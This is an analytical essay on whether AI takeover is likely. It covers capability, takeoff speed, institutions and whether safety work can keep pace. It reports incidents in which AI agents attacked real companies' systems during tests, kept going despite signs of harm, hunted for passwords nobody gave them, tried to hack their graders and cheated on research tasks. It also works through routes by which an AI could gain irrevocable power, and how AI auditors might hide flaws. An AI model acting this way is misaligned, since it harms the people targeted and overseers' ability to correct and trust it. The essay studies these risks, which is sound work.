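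OpenAI had its own failures, which led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in that case was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's process for training models. He also notes that Anthropic found its incidents only because events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This weakens the *Risk Report*'s argument that Anthropic's monitoring would probably reveal any widespread misbehaviour.

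### Bad engineering or bad tendencies?

Yann LeCun blames such incidents on bad engineering. On this view, people built the test environments badly, and the systems did what people had asked. Anthropic's first account, in July, was similar. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation.

The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It attributes the attacks to two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased towards continuing the task, and recklessness, a willingness to keep going even when this could cause harm.

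To see what would distinguish the two readings, suppose a demolition crew knocks down an occupied house because the office told them it was empty. If the crew believed the office, the mistake was the office's, and they would have stopped if they had heard a voice from an upstairs window. But if they heard a voice, dismissed it as a radio and carried on, something was wrong with the crew as well.

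Anthropic ran a version of this test by replaying its incidents with altered evidence, and the results differed between models:

- As in the UK institute's replays, clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original incident when it realised that the target was real. In most of the reruns, it continued.
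- Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was authorised. When researchers added clues that it wasn't, the model attacked much less often.

LeCun's reading fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, although a sensible agent would have checked its assumption before attacking anyone. It fits Mythos 5 much less well. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take the evidence as a sign that the system was real than the model had been during its task. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

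Testing different models in the same badly built environment is another way to separate the readings. If the environment alone explained the behavior, the models should all behave alike. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and its successors in about 30%, so some of the difference must come from the models.

It would also help to know whether the same behaviour appears without a faulty test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. These cases show that the problem extends beyond cybersecurity, but LeCun could reply that researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures.

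Misbehavior during ordinary work is harder to explain away. While doing routine tasks for Anthropic's staff, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes searched for passwords that nobody had given them, occasionally after the software had warned them not to work around an obstacle. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored.

LeCun could widen his claim and say that training a model to be reckless is also bad engineering. That may well be true, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But he would then be accepting that the models had bad tendencies and adding only that engineers can fix them. That is reassuring only if engineers find and fix each one before it does serious damage.

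The incidents give much less support to the idea that current models seek power. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A model with a hidden aim might have kept its access after finishing the task, or used it for something unrelated. The transcripts show nothing like this, and in some cases the models tried to stop.

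Anthropic agrees with LeCun that better engineering would have prevented these attacks, since none could have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet. But many customers buy agents to work on the internet, and those agents couldn't do their job offline.

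## Is superior intelligence enough to take over?

The fifth linking assumption is that intelligence gives an AI system enough power to control humanity's future. That would take far more power than breaking into a company's database, which an AI agent on the internet can do.

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, and power means the ability to bring about outcomes. People can have a lot of one and little of the other. A political prisoner may be more intelligent than everyone in the government that jailed her and still be unable to leave her cell. A king can start a war by signing an order, even if he is not very intelligent.

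### How a definition can hide the step

Some definitions of intelligence make it look as if superior intelligence automatically brings power. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding criticises an essay that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system that is more intelligent in this sense is, by definition, better at achieving goals. But researchers mostly measure AI with tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. If someone calls a system superintelligent because it passes those tests, and then concludes that it will achieve its goals in the world, they have switched from one meaning of intelligence to the other.

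Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They could design better machines, but he notes that most machines and energy technology already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. Machines in that range can double their efficiency only once or twice.

The example works well against predictions of explosive economic growth, which Vinding also doubts. It is less useful against predictions of a takeover, because power over people is relative. Someone seizing a country needs to control its existing power stations, not improve them. Vinding's more relevant objection is that he finds it extremely hard to imagine one agent, or a set of agents, gaining control of technology that so many people run together.

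### Why MIRI expects superintelligence to win

MIRI first claims that AI won't stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the game in three days and became stronger than any person. MIRI also points out that human brains stopped growing partly for reasons unrelated to the limits of thought. Bigger brains would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. But engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

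Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI could run more copies of itself as it gained computers, and the copies could share information in ways that people can't. MIRI therefore suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI expects such an AI to defeat humanity with better technology, as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

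The claim that intelligence can rise above the human level is persuasive, because it would be a strange coincidence if the limit that the birth canal places on brain size matched the highest intelligence that physics allows. Kelly (2017) questions the claim in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asking why humans couldn't already be at the maximum.

MIRI is less convincing about how quickly AI surpasses people. It claims in its essay that AI vastly outperforms humans at a skill almost as soon as it has the skill at all. On the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics and writing code, and a defender of the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. The critic thought that three years with AI systems at roughly human level would make a takeover about a third as likely.

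The comparison between armies also has a weakness, because a modern army wins with tanks, fuel and trained crews as well as knowledge. A few hundred modern engineers who arrived in the 11th century without tools would understand tanks but might need decades to produce the steel. MIRI quotes a similar comparison by Stuart Russell, who says that people would lose to machines in the world as they already lose at chess. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and a program that started with only its king and pawns would lose to a decent club player.

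MIRI adds that a superintelligence could attempt many approaches at once and would need only one to work. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. But people could also discover the attempts. If they had a 10% chance of noticing the preparations for each, they would have about an 88% chance of noticing at least one. Making many attempts therefore helps only a system that can hide nearly all of them or act before people respond.

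### Thinking faster than the world allows

Kelly and Steven Pinker both object to treating intelligence as a single quantity. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of how to pursue particular goals. Kelly points out that squirrels beat people at one kind of thinking, because a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns. He expects machines to beat people at many kinds of thinking, but doubts that any one machine will beat them at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs.

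Progress since then has weakened this objection. In 2018 Pinker knew of no project to build an AI with general abilities, and he called existing systems idiot savants. The leading companies now openly pursue that goal, and a single model can write software, prove theorems and break into computers. Models' abilities are still uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. But a system could take over without being superior at everything, because some abilities don't matter for a takeover.

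A more durable objection is that thinking can't replace experience of the world. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. A superintelligence couldn't learn how cells age just by reading every paper on the subject, because someone would have to run more experiments, and nobody can speed up a living cell. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so people still have to check them against the real thing.

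Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself. Getting the chip made would still require a factory with materials from around the world, enormous amounts of energy and highly specialised equipment.

MIRI accepts that testing takes time. It compares the problem to shopping, where a car that goes 100 times faster doesn't get the groceries home 100 times sooner. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If testing takes up a share *t* of a project's time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then:

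Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [t + (1 − t) ÷ s]

Suppose a new technology normally takes ten years to develop, six of thinking and four of testing. An AI working at 10,000 times human speed would finish the thinking in about five hours. The tests would still take four years, so the whole project would go only 2.5 times faster.

MIRI replies that fast thinkers can manage with fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day because testing is cheap, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. Every test would seem slow to a superintelligence, so it could plan every project as carefully as a space probe. If better planning cut the testing from four years to one, the whole project would go ten times faster. That speedup would be a huge advantage over rivals without such help, but it is a thousand times smaller than the difference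 in thinking speed. People would also have a year to notice the project.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

These delays are shortest in software, where a test may take seconds and a copy costs almost nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned about this area after the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

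Amodei thinks a swarm with similar misalignment but greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his essay on 12 September, so that period runs from about March to September 2027.

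This is a warning about what a badly misaligned swarm could do, and Amodei thinks developers can still prevent it. Even if it happened, it wouldn't in itself be a takeover of humanity. $500 billion in damage would be less than 0.5% of the world's annual output, which is more than $100 trillion. People would still have armies, courts and power stations, and they could disconnect computers, although this would badly hurt countries that rely on the internet for payments and hospital records.

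Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. His warning is good support for the idea that a capable system could gain control of computers with little outside help. Its control over people would depend on how much they rely on those computers.

### Groups and corporations

Grace describes two ways superhuman AI might gain control. It could destroy humanity rapidly, or gradually accumulate power because its intelligence gave it better access to resources. She doubts that individual intelligence explains human success, because people became powerful largely by working in groups, sharing discoveries and building on them over generations. A genius born 50,000 years ago might have spent most days looking for food, while a person of average intelligence today can fly across an ocean.

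This is a good objection to the idea that one mind slightly cleverer than any person would dominate the rest. It works less well against MIRI's nation of scientists, which is a group and would begin with everything people have written down. At first, though, that nation would lack the land, machines and trading partners that people have also inherited.

Grace also compares AI systems with corporations. A large company can do far more than any individual, and its goals don't fully match the public's, yet companies haven't taken over the world. Anyone who predicts an AI takeover therefore has to identify something besides superhuman ability that makes AI more dangerous than a company.

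Copies of an AI might not have two weaknesses that companies have. The people in a company can resign, refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a large company loses a lot of time to meetings.

The history of companies is also less reassuring than it seems. The East India Company began as a group of London merchants and ended up ruling much of India with its own army. But it relied on more than cleverness. The English Crown had given it a trading monopoly and the right to wage war, and Indian bankers and soldiers worked for it.

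### What institutions can stop

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform society. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

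dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks one of their diagrams captures the heart of the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable system will be a more powerful one, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't take that step for granted. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that some writers expect advanced AI simply to dissolve human institutions.

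Kapoor and Narayanan's November 2026 article with Rishi Bommasani puts more emphasis on how far AI may advance. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

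Clinical trials delay a company that wants to sell a drug legally, but they wouldn't delay an AI system that ignored the law. So something that slows the benefits of AI isn't necessarily a barrier to takeover. The institutions that matter most are those that can stop someone who refuses to cooperate, such as courts, police forces, banks that can freeze an account and data centres that can cut off a customer.

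Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. Some reforms could remove a barrier by accident. If a government let an AI approve loans or licences to save time, the AI would gain authority that officials had held under the slower process. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. That is fair, because barriers that last ten years may still fail within thirty.

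### A system that starts with nothing

Suppose a company builds a system that is far better than any person at research and persuasion but has no money, legal standing or physical reach. Suppose also that it wants power, so the only question is whether it could get it. Pinker thinks it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. MIRI expects it to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could win. The table shows what it might gain legally.

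| What it needs | What it could earn or arrange | What people might hand over | Who could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Income from research and advice | Budgets and investments to manage | Owners and banks |
| Legal standing | Contracts that a person or company signs | Authority to decide on a company's behalf | Directors, courts and lawmakers |
| Physical reach | Paid work by contractors and laboratories | Control of factories, vehicles and robots | Workers and the equipment's owners |
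| Computing power | More capacity as its work gains value | Responsibility for running other AI systems | The developer and the data centre |
| Trust | A record of being right | Deference on questions people can't check | Anyone who stops believing it |

Money would be the easiest resource for an AI to get. If 1,000 copies of it each did work worth $200 an hour around the clock, they would earn about $1.75 billion a year. The money would belong to the company that ran them, but the company might well let such a successful system manage some of it.

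An AI's lack of a body matters less than it might seem. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that works entirely through a computer but can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Human rulers also depend on other people to act for them. Few could physically overpower their own bodyguards, and their power consists mostly of other people's willingness to obey.

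Pinker is therefore right that the system would need human cooperation, but it could buy much of that cooperation. People also cooperate without knowing the purpose of their work. For example, an accountant who prepares a company's tax return rarely knows the directors' long-term plans.

The last column of the table shows a greater obstacle. Everything the system gained lawfully would come through people who could later withdraw it. An investment manager may control billions of dollars, but she loses that control when her clients dismiss her. To take over, the system would have to turn its access into control that people couldn't revoke.

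Persuasion would help the system, but each person it approached could refuse or raise the alarm. If its plan required 30 officials to agree and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so, all 30 would agree only about 21% of the time. The system would do better if its plan needed fewer people or if officials had stopped checking its advice.

### Would many AI systems check one another?

People might also have AI on their side. Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that humanity could fight back with many tools, including comparably powerful AI systems that share human aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Rival systems could check the research of the system in the test case and warn people about flaws in its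 arguments. They could also offer the same services, so nobody would have to depend on it.

How well AI systems can check one another depends on whether they fail in different ways. Suppose three systems check every important action, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same actions, 100 in 1,000 do. The systems could also help one another, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

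AI systems with different goals might be less likely to cooperate with each other, but they wouldn't necessarily protect people, who could be harmed in conflicts between the systems.

In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of MIRI's position compared AI to dragons. A city may have 100 of them, each with an owner who expects it to be loyal. The owners learned to handle baby dragons, and the city will survive only if those lessons still work once the dragons can burn it down. The critic replied that lessons often do carry over, much as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

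All 100 dragons could fail in the same way, as copies of one model could. But if training makes only some of them loyal, a disloyal dragon would face loyal ones as strong as itself.

### Could people hand over control without a contest?

People could lose control of society gradually, without any AI system trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to human needs. Losses in one area could lead to losses in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the law.

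MIRI's comparison with horses illustrates the danger of no longer being needed. Once people had cars, they stopped relying on horses and sent many of them to be made into glue. Unlike horses, humans start with votes, property and a say over how AI is used, so they have a chance to act before they lose their influence.

Even people who expect humans to stay in control foresee a lot of delegation. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in an interview that chief executives could in future leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Competition would encourage this, because managers who reviewed every decision would slow their company down.

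*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how delegation could become permanent disempowerment. In this scenario, people transfer important authority to AI, their influence gradually shrinks, and they eventually lose every realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

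A legal right to switch an AI off may not be enough, though. Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply. In the first year, human engineers could take back control within an hour. Twenty years later the council can still legally switch the AI off, but doing so would leave the city without water, because the engineers have retired, nobody has trained replacements and the new pumps have no manual controls.

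If the AI keeps supplying water as people want, the city depends on it but hasn't suffered a takeover. But the AI already has the kind of power that the system in the test case would have had to gain, which matters if its goals conflict with theirs. Greater capability makes such dependence more likely because people delegate more to a reliable system, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. The outcome also depends on what people choose to do. The city could keep a team of engineers trained and have them run the pumps by hand one day a month, though this would cost money and reduce efficiency.

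## Can safety work keep pace with capability?

The sixth linking assumption is that safety work lags behind capability. Capability can rise without raising the risk of a takeover if people's ability to align, test and contain AI systems improves faster.

Suppose that without safety research, growing capability would make AI systems four times as dangerous each year. If safety research divides that danger by three each year, the remaining danger still grows by a third annually and is about four times as great after five years. With the same growth in capability, research that divides the danger by five each year would shrink it to about a third of its original level over the same period.

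### Problems we can expect to solve

The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. But he thinks we can reasonably expect to solve some problems before we know how, and he compares controlling AI to improving batteries. When he wrote, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could yet build a battery that lasted much longer, but engineers knew roughly where the improvements would come from. By contrast, no existing technology suggested a way to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, so building a cage for one would have been odd.

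His main reason is that agency comes in degrees. In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first AI agents to be similar, with a lot of knowledge but little skill at acting on it. If one of them had a bad goal, people would notice and correct it. For example, a computer that was supposed to study cancer but had the goal of causing it might reveal this by telling staff to smoke and use sunbeds.

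Agar concludes that delaying AI would be a mistake, because the solution will come from progress in AI and so would be delayed too.

He was right about the order of events. Language models contained a great deal of knowledge years before they could carry out long tasks, and the agents that attacked real computers in 2026 were clumsy enough for people to catch them. He was less accurate in expecting programmers to fix reckless behaviour by rewriting the offending lines of code, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from particular lines.

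The comparison with batteries also leaves out timing. Weak batteries caused no disasters, so engineers could take as long as they needed to improve them. But developers shouldn't deploy an AI system that needs better safety methods now just because they expect to have those methods in ten years.

### When there is no second attempt

According to Agar, Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry that people may not get many attempts at controlling a superintelligence. Agar replies that machines will become autonomous gradually, so there will be plenty of "do overs".

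People will have many encounters with weak AI systems, but if the first encounter with a system able to take over goes badly, they can't try again. A clumsy agent with a bad goal fails where people can see it, while a skilled one might behave well until it expects a takeover to succeed. People could therefore see fewer failures even if they haven't fixed the underlying problem.

Engineers do sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Apollo 11 was able to land on the Moon without a rehearsal of the landing because earlier flights had tested nearly everything else. But an AI system, unlike a spacecraft, could recognise a test and behave better during it.

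Agar's argument is therefore strongest if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and if people have time to learn from them.

### How much time a takeoff allows

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. The shorter it is, the fewer chances people have to find a failure, work out its cause and fix it before the next systems arrive.

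| Takeoff | What happens | Learning from early failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Superintelligence follows within weeks or months | People may still be studying one failure when much stronger systems replace the one that failed |
| Gradual | Systems improve over many years | Each generation gives a warning about the next, as long as its failures are visible |
| Bottlenecked | AI speeds up most research, but something slow, such as experiments or chip production, holds back the rest | People gain time, but may lose it suddenly if the bottleneck disappears |

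If a company needs six months for each round of repairs, it could finish none in a three-month takeoff, three in 18 months and 20 in ten years.

The middle figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pauses in AI development, uses that estimate and assumes that progress accelerates. In the model, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. The first two of the company's three rounds of repairs would therefore deal with systems in the first half, and the third would finish only at the end of the 18 months.

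### Can AI accelerate its own progress?

The classic argument for a fast takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

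Whether the feedback causes an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes AI researchers twice as fast. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that 6.75. Any number of doublings would then take less than 48 months in total, so growth would explode until it met some physical limit. If every doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

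Thorstad's paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He points out that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks in research and physical limits on chips and energy. Huge growth in computing power has also often brought much smaller gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

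The figure for chips does little damage to Good's argument. An 18-fold increase over roughly 20 doublings means that each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. A machine whose research speed doubled every time would easily overcome that. Thorstad's other points are stronger because they give reasons to doubt that research speed would double, such as the fact that a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't produce twice as many discoveries.

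Slow tests limit what fast thinking can achieve, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, sees a similar limit on the gains from faster coding at Anthropic. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

### The evidence of late 2026

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27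 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

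A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can leave a model alone for 27 hours of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and people don't always define success in advance. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

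METR also sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how much AI is accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. When they included other developers' models, the overall figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

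According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns. That counts against Thorstad, but outsiders can't check it fully. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it also thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

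Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

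Both statements could be true. If research is getting harder, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old rate. The situation may also have changed between October and late November.

All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's visit to Anthropic for this update.

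These are judgements informed by several extrapolations, most of which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The group's earlier models gave the acceleration it now infers less than a 4% chance. That is a good reason to revise the forecasts, but also a reason to doubt how well anyone can model this process. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

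All of this evidence concerns capability. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but no published measure tracks safety progress the way time horizons track capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### When slowing down helps

If safety research is behind, an obvious remedy is to slow capability research. Gan's models show why that can either lower or raise the total risk. They separate two dangers. State hazard is the danger of having a model in use, and it builds up with every month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan combines them like this:

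Danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both the state hazard and the step hazard. If a company takes twice as long to make the same gain in capability, it faces the state hazard for twice as many months, while the total step hazard stays the same. Slowing down therefore lowers the risk only if the company learns enough about safety in the extra time.

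Suppose a company could train a much stronger model today, with a 10% chance of catastrophe from that step, or wait a year. The table shows the approximate total risk if the company waits. For simplicity, the figures exclude the danger of using the stronger model later and any fall in state hazard during the year.

| Danger from using the current model | Year's research halves the step danger | Year's research cuts the step danger by a tenth |
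|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a month | 2.4% + 5% = 7.4% | 2.4% + 9% = 11.4% |
| 1% a month | 12% + 5% = 17% | 12% + 9% = 21% |

The top left case, where the current model is fairly safe and the research is productive, is the only one in which waiting carries less risk than the 10% from going ahead. If the current model is dangerous, the company would do better to wait and also withdraw that model during the year.

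Agar claims that delay only postpones the solution. He would be right if researchers could learn about safety only by building stronger systems. But if they can learn from the systems they already have, a pause gives them time to catch up.

Gan's main scenario is much more alarming than the table. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Safety research halves the danger about every eight months with 5% of a company's computing power, and would halve it every 2.9 months with all of it. The final model would need about 5.8 halvings to meet a risk limit of roughly 1% a month, so the company would have to spend about 17 months only on safety research. If the research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet that limit without delaying development by more than a year.

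A delay of that length matters because developers have rivals. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race and 27% if both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes its takeoff, but only to 79% if the second country also goes on to finish. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a pause may achieve little if one developer later repeats the dangerous steps with less care.

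### Can AI do the safety work?

AI might also help safety research catch up. According to Gan, Amodei argues that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. In its search for incidents, Anthropic has already used Claude to review millions of transcripts, more than any human team could have read in the same time.

The results on harder research are mixed. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes agents that examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent found the flaw in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it in 42%.

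Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI cleverer than themselves. Training this way usually brings out only part of what the strong model can do. Human researchers recovered 23% of the missing performance in a week, while the agents recovered 97% in about five days. But the agents' method gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, and some of the agents found ways to cheat.

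That problem had an automatic score, which much safety research lacks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, which is a kind of safety work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. But the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

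If this pattern lasts, AI will speed up capability research before it speeds up safety research to the same degree. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can grade, such as making a program run faster. They have no automatic way to grade an argument that a superintelligence would be safe.

An AI's honesty matters most where people can't check its work. If an AI produces a mathematical proof, a computer can verify it, whatever the AI's motives. But if an AI reports that it searched a new model for bad goals and found none, people have to trust that it searched properly and reported what it found.

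Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that an honest AI auditor would catch 90% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. If the honest auditor reports no problems, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. If there is a 30% chance that the auditor would cover up a problem, it catches only 63% of dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a clean report is about 8.5%. An auditor that always covers up problems would clear every model, so the chance would stay at 20%.

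An AI auditor is most likely to hide a new model's flaws when both come from the same training, because whatever made the new model dangerous may also have made the auditor dishonest. Developers can reduce this risk by using auditors from different companies, or older models they have studied for longer. They can also plant known flaws in some models to see whether the auditor reports them, although an auditor that recognised the planted flaws could report those and still hide real ones.

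An AI can give a misleading report without lying. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish its task. If developers asked a model with that tendency to make its successor safe, it might conclude too easily that it had succeeded. To help safety work keep pace, an AI therefore has to look for evidence against its own results as carefully as for evidence in their favour.
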